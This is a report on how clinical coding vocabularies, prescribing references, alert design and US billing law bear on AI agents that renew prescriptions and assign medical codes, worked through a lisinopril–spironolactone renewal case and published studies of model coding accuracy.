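# How medical codes, prescribing references, clinical guidelines and law constrain AI in clinical workflows

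## What governs clinical work, and what an AI agent does in it

Most care reaches a patient through a clinical workflow, a routine sequence of steps. Someone makes a request, a suitably qualified clinician decides, the decision goes into the record as an order, a nurse, pharmacist or laboratory carries out the order, and someone later checks how the patient is doing. In many countries, nearly all of this now passes through the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's clinical record and that clinicians use to place orders.

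Until recently, a person made the decisions and typed them in. AI agents have begun to take over some of these steps. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out parts of a task itself, such as querying a record or sending a prescription, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Epic, which makes medical record software, is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). Most of the rules that apply to these agents, including medical codes, dose limits, standards of care and licensing laws, were written for human staff before the agents existed. They affect software in ways their writers seldom had in mind.

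### How a prescription gets renewed

To renew a long-term medicine such as a blood-pressure tablet, the patient or the pharmacy sends a request to a clinician's electronic in-basket. Some services check the patient's identity first. *External prescription circulation and chronic medication refills via internet hospital* describes a Chinese service in which patients log in under their real names, file a request with the recorded diagnosis, drug and dose, and pay the consultation fee through their medical insurance before the doctor on duty sees the request.

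Next comes the review, which is the clinical part of the job. The clinician should check when the patient was last seen, whether laboratory tests are up to date, and whether the notes suggest that the drug is working. According to *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, a study of blood-pressure renewals, the usual renewal screen shows little of this, and clinicians with overflowing in-baskets are unlikely to look for it. Under Finnish rules, a physician may renew a prescription only after confirming that the patient needs the drug, either by examining the patient or from the records. Even so, the Finnish study *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* has the subtitle "Therapeutic Decision or Technical Task?", and the answer matters a good deal once software can do technical tasks.

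If the clinician agrees to the renewal, she enters the drug, dose and quantity as an order. The drug is entered as a code from a controlled vocabulary, an official list of clinical concepts with a unique code for each, so that the pharmacy's and insurer's computers identify the same drug. Software then compares the order with the rest of the record. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes how this works at two hospitals in Riyadh. The system checks the patient's current and past medications against a set of rules and displays a message when a rule is triggered. Some rules came with the software, and the hospitals' pharmacists adapted the rest to local practice. Seven of the eleven kinds of medication alert in use had some local tailoring. Two hospitals that buy the same product can therefore apply different checks to the same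 prescription.

The finished prescription goes to the pharmacy over a network, and the prescriber receives information about the patient's insurance coverage over the same kind of network. *A Theoretical Approach to Electronic Prescription System* lists an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who did what, among the benefits of doing this electronically. The pharmacist then dispenses the drug. The last step is follow-up, which for many drugs means a blood test some weeks later.

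### Four sources of rules

Technical standards set the format in which systems record and send information. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used standard for exchanging health data, defines a record type for medication orders. A server can reject a message that does not fit this type, but it may still accept a correctly formatted order for the wrong drug.

Professional guidelines, the recommendations that bodies such as cardiology societies publish for a given condition, address whether the drug is the right one. Clinicians give them great weight but don't have to follow them. *Biochemical monitoring after initiation of aldosterone antagonist therapy* (Sinnott, Mansfield and colleagues, 2017) points out that a departure from a guideline may simply reflect care that suits the individual patient.

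Law determines who may act. In the United States, state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). Utah could start its pilot of AI renewals only because the state can waive laws for such trials. Contracts are the least visible of the four sources. An insurance policy determines which drugs the insurer pays for, and a hospital's agreement with a software vendor may specify what the product can do in the record and who bears the loss if it goes wrong.

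The four categories overlap. A drug's label is a legal document because a regulator approves its text, yet doctors may lawfully prescribe doses other than those it lists.

### How firmly a rule binds

How firmly a rule binds at the moment of ordering depends on how the software implements it, not on the rule's source. A hard stop blocks the action. A warning interrupts the user, who may override it, sometimes only after giving a reason. Advice appears on the screen or in a document without interrupting the user.

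Researchers define a hard stop differently. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, it is an alert that aims to prevent any scan order outside the guideline. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a hard stop may allow the user to proceed after taking a required step, such as consulting a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* has the loosest definition, which covers any alert that requires a response before the prescriber can continue. All three are obstacles for a busy doctor, but software can answer a dialogue box in milliseconds, so a hard stop of the loosest kind would hardly slow an agent down.

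The North Carolina study is also the clearest evidence that a rule's source doesn't determine how strongly it constrains prescribers. The state's STOP Act limits opioid prescriptions, and hospital administrators built it into their record systems in ways that ranged from advice to an outright block. Prescribers saw links to the text of the law, yes-or-no questions about compliance, warnings that they were over the limit, and quantities already filled in at three, five or seven days' supply. One administrator described alerts that made a longer prescription impossible.

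Clinicians dismiss 49 to 96% of drug-safety alerts, according to van der Sijs and colleagues. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites this range together with evidence that many alerts have little clinical relevance. But not every warning should become a hard stop, because the same review describes an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays in patients' treatment.

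Removing the option is an even stricter constraint. In three of the studies covered by *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, hospitals took a certain test or order off the clinicians' list, so clinicians could not select it and had nothing to override. The number of laboratory tests and spending both fell.

### What changes when an agent does the steps

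*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists, using de-identified Stanford patient records on a FHIR server. An agent receives an instruction and picks from 14 tools. Some read the problem list, laboratory results, medication orders and clinical notes in the record. Others write to the record, adding a prescription, a referral, an appointment or a message to the patient. Each call returns its result as text, and the agent then chooses its next call. A task takes 27 calls on average.

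An agent in this environment sees only the data it queries, whereas a doctor who opens a chart also notices things she was not looking for. If the agent never queries the medication orders, it does not know what other drugs the patient takes. It can also miss drugs recorded in another organisation's system. This is much less of a problem in Finland, which keeps every electronic prescription in one national database.

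Warnings also work differently for an agent, because a pop-up needs a person at a screen to read it. When an agent in PhysicianBench wrote an order, the tool returned the new record or a confirmation. If a hospital's drug-interaction check runs only in the ordering screen, an agent that writes orders through the data interface would never trigger it. If the check runs on the server, the agent gets a refusal or a message that it has to handle. The list of tools is also a constraint, and of the firmest kind, because an agent without a tool for writing prescriptions cannot write them.

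Rules for clinicians leave gaps that clinicians fill with judgment, drawing on training and common sense. For an AI agent, someone has to decide in advance which cases it may finish and which it must hand to a licensed clinician, a step called escalation. In the Utah pilot, after the early stages of physician review, the system escalates only when its own rules require it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

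The best of the twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt, but only 28% in all three attempts. The failures were spread across finding the data, reasoning about it and acting on it, so no single fix would have removed most of them. The results date from May 2026 and come from difficult specialist cases. Models have improved since, and a renewal is probably easier than most of the tasks. Still, the drop from 46% to 28% means that an agent given the same chart and the same instruction can get a case right on one run and wrong on the next, so a single successful test is weak evidence of reliability.

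### The lisinopril case

A 66-year-old woman has heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, meaning her left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. She asks an AI agent to renew her lisinopril, 20 mg daily. Since her doctor last prescribed it, a cardiologist has added spironolactone, 25 mg daily. Her last potassium and kidney tests were 14 months ago.

Each prescription is unremarkable on its own. For heart failure, a current American label, RemedyRepack's *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026), gives a starting dose of 5 mg of lisinopril daily, increased as tolerated up to 40 mg. According to Guideline Central's comparison (2026), the European guideline of August 2026 gives a target dose of 20 to 35 mg for lisinopril and a starting dose of 12.5 to 25 mg for spironolactone.

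Taking lisinopril and spironolactone together can cause hyperkalaemia, an excess of potassium in the blood that can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a drug that damps the hormone system through which the body retains salt and sheds potassium. Spironolactone blocks aldosterone, the last hormone in that system, so the kidneys excrete less potassium. The British product information for spironolactone, which the medicines regulator MHRA publishes, contains a warning that use with ACE inhibitors may lead to severe hyperkalaemia.

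Cardiologists nevertheless prescribe the two drugs together on purpose. The main American guideline, *2022 AHA/ACC/HFSA Guideline for the Management of Heart Failure* (Heidenreich et al., 2022), recommends adding spironolactone or the related drug eplerenone to drugs like lisinopril for patients with symptoms and a reduced ejection fraction. Patients must have a potassium below 5.0 mEq/L and an eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter, above 30. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) now gives this class of drugs its strongest grade of recommendation in chronic heart failure, whatever the ejection fraction.

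Monitoring makes the pair acceptable. The guideline by Heidenreich and colleagues calls for potassium and kidney tests about one week after starting the drug, again at four weeks, and then every six months, and for stopping the drug if potassium will not stay below 5.5. Serious hyperkalaemia affected fewer than 1% of patients in two large trials, but the guideline cautions that trial patients were younger, had fewer other illnesses and were closely monitored. By this schedule, a test from 14 months ago is too old, no matter when the cardiologist started the spironolactone. Other texts are vaguer. The lisinopril label, as reproduced in the database DrugCentral, says only that potassium should be checked "frequently" when lisinopril is taken with such a drug. *Practical Implementation of Steroidal and Nonsteroidal Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists*, from September 2026, is exact about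 the first week but then says only "regularly". A program needs a number to determine whether a test is overdue, although a clinician can work with these words.

Her overdue tests are not unusual. Sinnott and colleagues followed 10,546 British patients already taking an ACE inhibitor or a related drug who started spironolactone or eplerenone between 2004 and 2014. Within two weeks, 31% had a blood test, and within a year 95% did, but only about 1% had roughly the full set of tests that British guidance recommended. Patients whose potassium was already high were no more likely than others to get an early test, although their risk of hyperkalaemia was greater. Among those whose first test showed a potassium of 6 or more, about half stopped taking the drug within the following month. Comparisons between an agent and human practice should use these figures, not the guideline.

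The authorities have also disagreed about combining these drugs. In February 2016 the MHRA published a warning, *Spironolactone and renin-angiotensin system drugs in heart failure*, which followed a coroner's report, according to CPRD, the British research database of patient records. Pharmacy Magazine's *UKCPA* reported that specialists found the advice confusing and contrary to recognised guidance. The MHRA issued a clarification that December. Its expert advisers considered the advice consistent with spironolactone's product information, but the MHRA now advises clinicians to use the combination "with caution". Primary Care Notebook's *Spironolactone and ACEI or ARBs* still has the original wording, "not routinely recommended", so an AI agent that looked up the combination there would retrieve ten-year-old advice that the regulator has since softened.

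Refusing the request is no safe default either, because it could leave a woman with heart failure without a drug that guidelines strongly advise her to keep taking. The case therefore raises a string of questions for whoever builds the agent and whoever runs it:

- Which code identifies what she takes: the ingredient, the 20 mg tablet, or one manufacturer's package? Does the diagnosis code in her record show that her pumping function is reduced?
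- Which dose is acceptable when nobody has measured her kidney function for 14 months?
- Which interaction check should fire, with what force, and does the agent receive it at all?
- Which guideline step applies? The agent might renew in full, renew for a short period and order a blood test, or hold the prescription until the result is in.
- Who may authorise the renewal: the agent, her primary-care doctor, the cardiologist, a pharmacist?
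- Who must be told, and does that include telling the patient that an AI system handled her request?
- What goes into the log: only the final prescription, or also the data that the agent read, the warnings it received and the version of the rules it applied?

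## Controlled vocabularies: what a system can record and order

Software that checks a dose, looks for an interaction or bills an insurer works mainly from codes, not from the words a doctor reads. To renew the 66-year-old woman's lisinopril, an AI agent has to recognise the codes for her heart failure, her tablets and her potassium tests, then write the correct code for the new prescription.

### What each vocabulary is for

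SNOMED CT is the most detailed of the general clinical vocabularies. *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 368,285 active concepts, including diagnoses, procedures and findings. The concepts form a network, so a program can work out that heart failure with reduced ejection fraction is a kind of heart failure. National health services and some companies add their own concepts in sets called extensions.

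Clinicians use SNOMED CT to describe a patient. Health authorities and insurers use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes, to count illnesses and pay for their treatment. The United States has its own enlarged version of the tenth revision, ICD-10-CM. The 2025 edition has 97,584 codes, of which 74,260 are specific enough to go on a bill, according to *Synthetic Hospital* (2026). ICD-11 came into force in 2022 with a new code structure, but many countries still use ICD-10.

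LOINC identifies laboratory tests and other measurements. Several systems cover drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* describes RxNorm, the American system, as a set of normalized drug names and a tool for linking the drug terminologies that hospitals and pharmacies already use. Britain's National Health Service has the dictionary of medicines and devices (dm+d). The Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification (ATC) groups drugs by the organ system they act on and by their chemistry. Researchers use it to compare drug consumption, but a pharmacist couldn't fill a prescription from an ATC code because it doesn't give a tablet strength.

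Countries combine these systems differently, and a code that is obsolete in one country can be correct in another. *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology*, a South Korean study, coded diagnoses in the Korean version of ICD, laboratory tests in LOINC and everything in SNOMED CT. It used a volume of ICD-9-CM for operations because Korea's health statistics still depend on it, although American hospitals stopped using it in 2015.

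### The lisinopril case in codes

| What the record has to express | Vocabulary | Code | Official name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her diagnosis, in the clinical record | SNOMED CT | 703272007 | Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction |
| Her diagnosis, on an American bill | ICD-10-CM | I50.22 | Chronic systolic (congestive) heart failure |
| Her diagnosis, in ICD-11 | ICD-11 | BD11.2 | Left ventricular failure with reduced ejection fraction |
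| Her tablet | RxNorm | 314077 | Lisinopril 20 mg oral tablet |
| Her drug, in consumption statistics | ATC | C09AA03 | Lisinopril |
| The overdue blood test | LOINC | 2823-3 | Potassium [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma |

"Systolic" heart failure is the older name for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, so the SNOMED CT and ICD-10-CM codes for the diagnosis refer to the same condition, although their names share few words.

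Coding the drug takes more care because RxNorm has a code for each level of detail. The National Library of Medicine's *Appendix 5* sets out these levels, from an ingredient alone to a branded product. Lisinopril 10 mg shows how the levels build on each other. The identifiers in this example come from NDCList's *Lisinopril 10 mg Oral Tablet* and *Zestril 10 mg Oral Tablet, Once-Daily*.

- Ingredient: lisinopril, 29046
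- Ingredient and strength: lisinopril 10 mg, 316151
- Ingredient, strength and dose form: lisinopril 10 mg oral tablet, 314076
- Ingredient, strength, dose form and brand: Zestril 10 mg oral tablet, 104377

For a renewal, the agent normally needs the RxNorm level that specifies ingredient, strength and dose form, so that the pharmacist can supply any manufacturer's 20 mg lisinopril tablet. The ingredient code alone would not specify the strength, and the branded code might lead to a more expensive product that the insurer won't pay for. A separate American scheme, the National Drug Code, numbers each manufacturer's package. Interaction rules apply to lisinopril in general, so to check for interactions the software has to follow RxNorm's links from the tablet back up to the ingredient.

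In RxNorm, her 20 mg tablet is number 314077 and the 10 mg tablet is 314076. RxNorm numbers have no check digit, so an agent that gets the last digit wrong can still name a real product. If it enters 314076 and the instruction remains one tablet a day, it halves her dose.

In Britain the agent would face a different problem, because a drug's code can change. The dm+d code for lisinopril 10 mg tablets changed from 318859000 to 42376111000001109 on 27 October 2023, according to OpenPrescribing's *VMP 42376111000001109* and Unilexicon's *Lisinopril 10mg tablets*. Older patient records contain the old code, as does much of the text used to train language models.

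LOINC has a separate code for each combination of substance, specimen and way of measuring. LOINC's *Part Descriptions* covers the usual potassium test, which reports moles per volume of serum or plasma. To find a patient's potassium results, a program typically searches for any code in a value set, a chosen subset of codes. HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, provides one such set in *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*. That set includes the usual test, repeat specimens, potassium by mass and potassium inside red blood cells.

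An agent that searches only for 2823-3 may miss a recent result under another code and wrongly conclude that the test is overdue. If it searches for every code on the list, it may find a result in milligrams and compare it with the guideline's limit of 5.5, which is in milliequivalents per litre. The agent therefore has to read the unit and the specimen as well as the number.

### How a system accepts or refuses a code

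A value set can also limit what someone may write. A drug field, for example, could accept only the codes on a hospital's formulary, its list of permitted drugs. FHIR ties a field to a value set through a "binding", and HL7's *valueset binding strength* (2026) defines how strong a binding can be. Under a required binding, the code must come from the set. Under an extensible binding, the code must come from the set if any listed code fits; otherwise, the sender may use another code or plain text. A preferred binding only encourages use of the set, and an example binding only illustrates the kind of code that belongs in the field. The draft of FHIR's sixth release adds "descriptive", which imposes no constraint of its own but can point to constraints in particular contexts.

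The definition of "extensible" relies on "human review" to decide that the set lacks a suitable code. An agent that fills in the field by itself makes that decision instead, and the receiving computer cannot check whether it was made properly.

The base FHIR standard sets a required binding for the status of a medication order, such as active or cancelled, but only an example binding for the drug itself. A server that enforces nothing beyond the base standard could therefore reject an order with a misspelled status but accept one with an unknown drug code. US Core, the American profile of FHIR, narrows this gap by giving the drug field an extensible binding to a set of RxNorm codes.

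Systems usually leave the check to a terminology server, which holds the official releases. The sender submits a code, the vocabulary it belongs to and the value set to check it against. HL7's *ValueSet operation validate code* specifies that the server returns true or false, and may add an error message and the code's proper name. The sender can also include a date to check whether a code was valid when the patient received treatment, which would help with the older British records for lisinopril.

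An agent can also send the name it associates with the code. In HL7's example, a sender submits LOINC code 1963-8 with the name "test", and the server returns false because the code stands for bicarbonate in serum. An agent that submitted 314076 as "lisinopril 20 mg oral tablet" could get the same result, which would usefully expose the mismatch. If it sent only the number, the server would have no name to compare.

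Rejecting a code has an effect only if the surrounding software acts on the rejection. In the system described in *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026), the model must repair its output when the official FHIR validator reports an error, but a warning is only logged. A validator generally reports a code outside an extensible set as a warning, because it can't determine whether a listed code would have fitted. With these settings, the model has to correct a code that violates a required binding, while a code outside an extensible set usually stays in the output.

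### Three ways for a code to be wrong

An invented code appears in no official release. A misassigned code is real but means something else, such as the code for a 10 mg tablet in the record of a patient on 20 mg. A vague code is correct but omits a detail that someone needs. For example, the ICD-10-CM code I50.9 means heart failure, unspecified. It is valid for billing, and this patient has heart failure. But a program that searches for patients with a reduced ejection fraction, because the guideline's advice depends on it, will not find her.

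Validation reliably catches invented codes. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) shows formally that a system that rejects every code outside the official ICD-10 list cannot assign a nonexistent one, whatever its model produces. The paper also states that no automated system fully eliminates valid codes for conditions the patient doesn't have. Checking a code's name against its number catches a misassigned code only when the two conflict. They will match if the agent misread the chart and then correctly looked up the code for the wrong condition. Vague codes pass validation unless someone has removed them from the value set.

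The order of the checks also matters. *Synthetic Hospital*, a project that builds artificial patient records, first looks up the code the language model suggested and accepts it if it is billable. It compares the diagnosis name with the official descriptions only if that lookup fails, so a billable code for the wrong disease would be accepted. The project treats SNOMED CT more cautiously and discards every identifier the model proposes.

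### Codes from memory

The simplest test of a model's recall of medical codes is to give it an official description and ask for the code. Soroush and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), and GPT-4 produced the exact ICD-10-CM code 33.9% of the time. In *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) tested, without search tools, eight open models of the kind a hospital can run on its own computers. The best, Llama-3.1-70B, got 31.9% of 12,542 ICD-10 entries and 28.0% of 6,799 ATC entries right, but only 0.3% of 30,966 ICD-11 entries, probably because ICD-11 is recent and rare in training text.

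The wrong ICD-10 codes in this test tended to be close to the right ones, on average three to five steps away in the classification's hierarchy, where the maximum is 14. A coder will find it harder to spot a wrong code for a neighbouring disease than an absurd one. Llama-3.1-70B also gave the exact official description for 2,131 ICD-10 codes, but in 1,189 of those cases it had failed to produce the code from the description. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that future systems combine the two directions, from code to description and from description to code.

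Training a model on medical data does not necessarily fix the problem. At Lausanne's university hospital in 2024, Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues tested a medical model on 200 fictitious emergency cases (*Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*). Reviewers rated its understanding of the question highly in 76% of cases, but found the relevance and completeness of its codes acceptable in 2%.

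Newer commercial models produce far more correct codes from memory. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol on 1,511 short diagnoses in Russian, a type of text that can contain abbreviations or misspellings. The model chose the right ICD-10 category 81.0% of the time without looking anything up. The category is only the first three characters of the code, so the answer for the lisinopril patient would be I50, which covers every kind of heart failure. A model could be scored correct for her without recording that her pumping function is reduced.

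SNOMED CT is harder to remember because its codes are long numbers with no visible link to the disease. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to code phrases in hospital discharge summaries (*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, 2026). Without a search tool, between 11 and 19% of the codes the models wrote did not exist in the current American edition. The study's headline range of 20 to 55% counts each distinct code once, however often the model used it, which gives more weight to invented codes that appear only once.

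Nearly all of these nonexistent codes broke SNOMED CT's format rules. Every SNOMED CT identifier ends in a check digit calculated from the digits before it, and most of the invented codes had the wrong one. A simple calculation would have caught them. Between 3 and 5% of the distinct codes were real but retired. The models also mixed in codes from extensions that belong to the British health service and to Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave LOINC codes instead of SNOMED CT codes. For MCV, a measure of red-cell size, it gave the right LOINC code in one place and the code for tumour size in another.

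The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding engine, and they used that engine to relabel the test documents. They acknowledge that this makes their accuracy comparison between the engine and the language models unfair. The count of nonexistent codes isn't affected, because it depends only on the official release. All three models now have successors.

In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model could ask unlimited questions of a source that held the correct descriptions but hid the codes. On one set of artificial records, the model still scored only 44 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes the model finds. Much of the loss came from the model converting descriptions into similar but wrong codes.

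### Lookup tools and constrained output

It makes sense not to rely on the model's memory for codes. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), a search engine proposed codes from a primary care classification and the model picked one. Of 33 models, 28 reached an F1 score above 0.8 out of 1, and the models invented almost no codes.

Constrained decoding prevents a language model from writing an invalid code. The model produces text in small pieces. The software arranges all valid codes in a tree by their shared beginnings and, at every step, removes the continuations that lead to no real code. After "I50.", for example, only characters that continue a valid heart-failure code remain. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to customs codes, cites earlier work that used it for ICD-10 codes on death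 certificates. The method adds little computation, but it guarantees only that the code exists. A model that misinterprets the case can still produce a valid code that is wrong for that case.

Search also limits the model, which can't choose a code that the search failed to return. When Born and colleagues gave each model five candidates per phrase, invented codes fell to almost zero, but the share of assigned codes that were correct dropped from roughly 70% to between 16 and 20%. The size of this loss is uncertain because their search was basic, the relabelled test set favours their own product, and another of their accuracy measures improved. Kopanichuk and colleagues measured the limit more clearly. Their list of ten candidates contained the right category 93% of the time, and a language model that chose from it was right 80% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.6-Sol was from memory.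 Their best system, which consulted the language model for fewer than a third of the diagnoses, reached 83%.

Hospitals can also do the mapping in advance, so an agent later picks from local terms that already have codes. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool on the diagnosis and surgery lists of nine South Korean university hospitals in four networks. GPT-4o translated the Korean terms, and a related model ranked SNOMED CT concepts by similarity. The first suggestion was right for 60 to 73% of terms, and one of the first five was right for 79 to 89%.

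The study also reports much higher accuracy at two of the networks, where the first suggestion was right for 97 to 98.5% of terms. The team had added mappings that experts had already confirmed at the other hospitals. About 95% of the terms at those two networks were then exact matches, probably because the hospitals shared record systems. At a network with less overlap, accuracy on surgical terms rose only from 62 to 66%. The high accuracy came mostly from reusing human work. Several authors work for Kakao Healthcare, which makes the tool.

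The tool could not report that no suitable concept existed, so it always offered one, even for the few hundred local terms that the experts had judged unmappable. A tool for an unsupervised agent would need to be able to report this, because forcing a choice produces wrong codes that still pass validation.

Lee and colleagues compared people and software on 2,261 short phrases from Seoul National University Hospital. Working alone, an agent using GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, ranked a correct concept first for 70% of the phrases. Three professional coders managed 84% by themselves and 87% with the agent's suggestions. The coders did the unaided round months before the assisted one, so some of this modest gain may come from practice. Half of the phrases needed more than one concept, and on a stricter measure that accounts for this, all three approaches scored between 62 and 67%.

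### Coding a real record

Most of these tests start with a phrase that someone has already selected. A coder working from a whole record has to decide which conditions affected this episode of care, which of them the notes confirm, and which codes belong together. The coder must also follow official rules that don't appear in the code descriptions. If the lisinopril patient also has high blood pressure, American guidelines require the coder to presume that it is connected with her heart failure unless her records state otherwise. The coder then has to list I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure) first and I50.22 after it, so a system that only matched "heart failure with reduced ejection fraction" to its correct code would submit an incomplete set.

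Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, built an ICD coding agent and tested it on real discharge summaries from one American institution. The agent could search the official index, open the full entry for a code with its rules, and consult the coding guidelines. A final tool accepted a code only if an earlier search had returned it, so the agent could not submit invented codes.

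The tools helped most with rare codes, where Claude Opus 4.6's F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.35. On common codes it rose from 0.50 to 0.58. An older type of program, trained on records from the same source, did better than Opus with the tools on common codes (0.66) but worse on rare ones (0.23). Across the six language models tested, only 36 to 56% of submitted codes matched those of the professional coders. For 74 to 95% of the incorrect codes, the agent had opened the full entry and read the official rules before submitting the code, but still misjudged the case.

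Another problem was that the agent's searches failed to find some of the codes needed for injuries. For a fall, the guidelines may call for one code for the fracture, another for how the person fell and a third for where it happened. Of the codes of this kind that the agent missed, 66 to 86% had never appeared in its search results. An agent needs the rule that requires a place code before it will search for one.

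Models also tend to assign too many codes. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that they coded symptoms whose cause was already in the record, such as difficulty walking in addition to the displaced disc that explained it. They also coded conditions that the doctor only suspected, which the rules for outpatient care discourage. Most near misses occurred at the most specific levels of ICD-10-CM.

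Training on real examples can make a model much better at assigning medical codes. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026), the F1 score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 18 to 73 out of 100 after training on coded notes. The result covers only the 50 most frequent codes in one collection of records, so it is little evidence of how well the model would handle rare codes.

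Human coders are an imperfect standard for judging AI coding. In studies cited in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), their accuracy ranged from about 50% to nearly 100%, with a median near 80% in some settings. Yock and colleagues point out that their reference codes include conditions that don't appear in the notes. Some of the agent's apparent errors may therefore be correct, and it could get a perfect score only by reproducing the coders' mistakes.

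### Wrong codes on a bill

A wrong code in a clinical record may mislead the next doctor, and using one on a bill can also break the law. American insurers use codes to decide whether and how much to pay. Upcoding means billing for a more serious condition or a more extensive service than the record supports. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a federal report estimating that improper payments for visits to doctors and similar services cost Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, billions of dollars in 2010.

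The main federal statute, the False Claims Act, applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. The penalty is up to three times the government's loss plus a fixed sum for every false claim, so the total can grow quickly when software prepares thousands of bills. Private whistleblowers, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

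An honest mistake does not violate the False Claims Act. But a provider that discovers an overpayment must report and return it, and knowingly keeping the money can itself create liability under the Act. In SuperValu (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it actually knew and believed, not on what a reasonable person might have thought.

Software has no knowledge or belief in this legal sense, so the question is what the people who chose it, tested it and read its error reports knew or believed. A hospital that audits a sample of its agent's codes, corrects the errors and repays the excess has a good argument that it acted honestly. That argument would be much weaker if the hospital kept billing after its own audit showed that the agent codes suspected conditions as confirmed. The vendor may also be liable, because the Act covers those who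 cause a false claim. How courts will apply these standards to an autonomous coding agent is still largely unsettled.

*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* treats extra codes as preferable to missing ones because human coders can delete an extra code more easily than they can notice a missing one. That is reasonable when a person reviews the list, but if the agent sends its codes straight to the insurer, the extra codes become claims for payment. Medicare pays private insurers more for members with certain serious diagnoses on record, such as heart failure. If an agent codes a note reading "possible heart failure" as I50.22, the terminology server would accept the code because it exists and has the correct name, and the government might pay for a disease that the patient doesn't have.

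## Prescribing references and formularies: which drugs and doses are allowed

A valid code shows only that a product exists. Four other sources determine whether lisinopril 20 mg suits a particular patient and whether her hospital or insurer allows it: the drug's approved label, a national reference, an interaction database and a local formulary. People often confuse these sources, partly because the best-known British reference is called the British National Formulary.

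### Labels, references, databases and formularies

A label is the official document for one manufacturer's medicine. It gives the approved uses, doses, warnings and contraindications, which are circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug. In Britain, the equivalent is the product information.

The British National Formulary (BNF) uses a single format to describe the medicines prescribed in Britain, including some established off-label uses. According to the UK Clinical Pharmacy Association's *Guide to the BNF*, it first appeared in 1949 to standardise prescribing practices after the Second World War. Despite its name, the BNF advises doctors but does not limit what they may prescribe. The United States has no single equivalent, so American clinicians rely on labels and commercial references.

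An interaction database restates this kind of text as rules that software can run. Companies such as First Databank sell these databases for use in EHRs and pharmacy systems. A typical rule has two drugs or drug classes, a severity grade and a warning message. Hospitals can change the severity or switch a rule off.

A formulary in the strict sense is a list of drugs that an organisation permits or pays for. The *Prescription drug list* from Select Health, an insurer in Utah, sorts drugs into tiers, and those on lower tiers usually cost patients less. Doctors can lawfully prescribe a drug that isn't on an insurer's list, but the patient may have to pay for it.

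| Source | Who writes it | How often it changes | May an AI developer copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved label | The manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | When new safety or dosing information emerges | Generally yes in the US, where the regulator publishes labels in bulk |
| BNF | Its publishers' editors, with expert advisers | Twice a year in print, more often online | Only with a licence, which the owners do not currently grant for AI products |
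| Interaction database | The vendor's pharmacists and other specialists | Usually weekly or monthly | Only under a contract with the vendor |
| Hospital or insurer formulary | Usually a committee of doctors and pharmacists | At committee meetings; insurers typically revise theirs at least yearly | Many insurers publish theirs; hospital lists are often internal |

An update takes effect only once the hospital installs it. An agent that reads the current label online may therefore find information that conflicts with an interaction database the hospital last updated months ago. The agent's builder has to decide in advance which source the agent should follow.

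### Copying the BNF

The BNF would be an obvious source for a British prescribing agent, but no organisation currently has permission to use its content in an AI tool or product, according to Pharmaceutical Press' *Use of BNF + BNFC content in artificial intelligence platforms and tools*. The BNF's owners advise hospitals to be cautious with any technology company that claims to have permission.

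The ordinary terms are also strict. Organisations outside the National Health Service (NHS) need a licence to use the BNF in any format, according to Pharmaceutical Press' *Information for prospective data licensing customers about BNF and BNFC content*. NHS staff can read it for free on the website of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes England's clinical guidelines. But Pharmaceutical Press' *Information regarding NHS Users* limits this access to reading and forbids NHS bodies to copy or scrape it.

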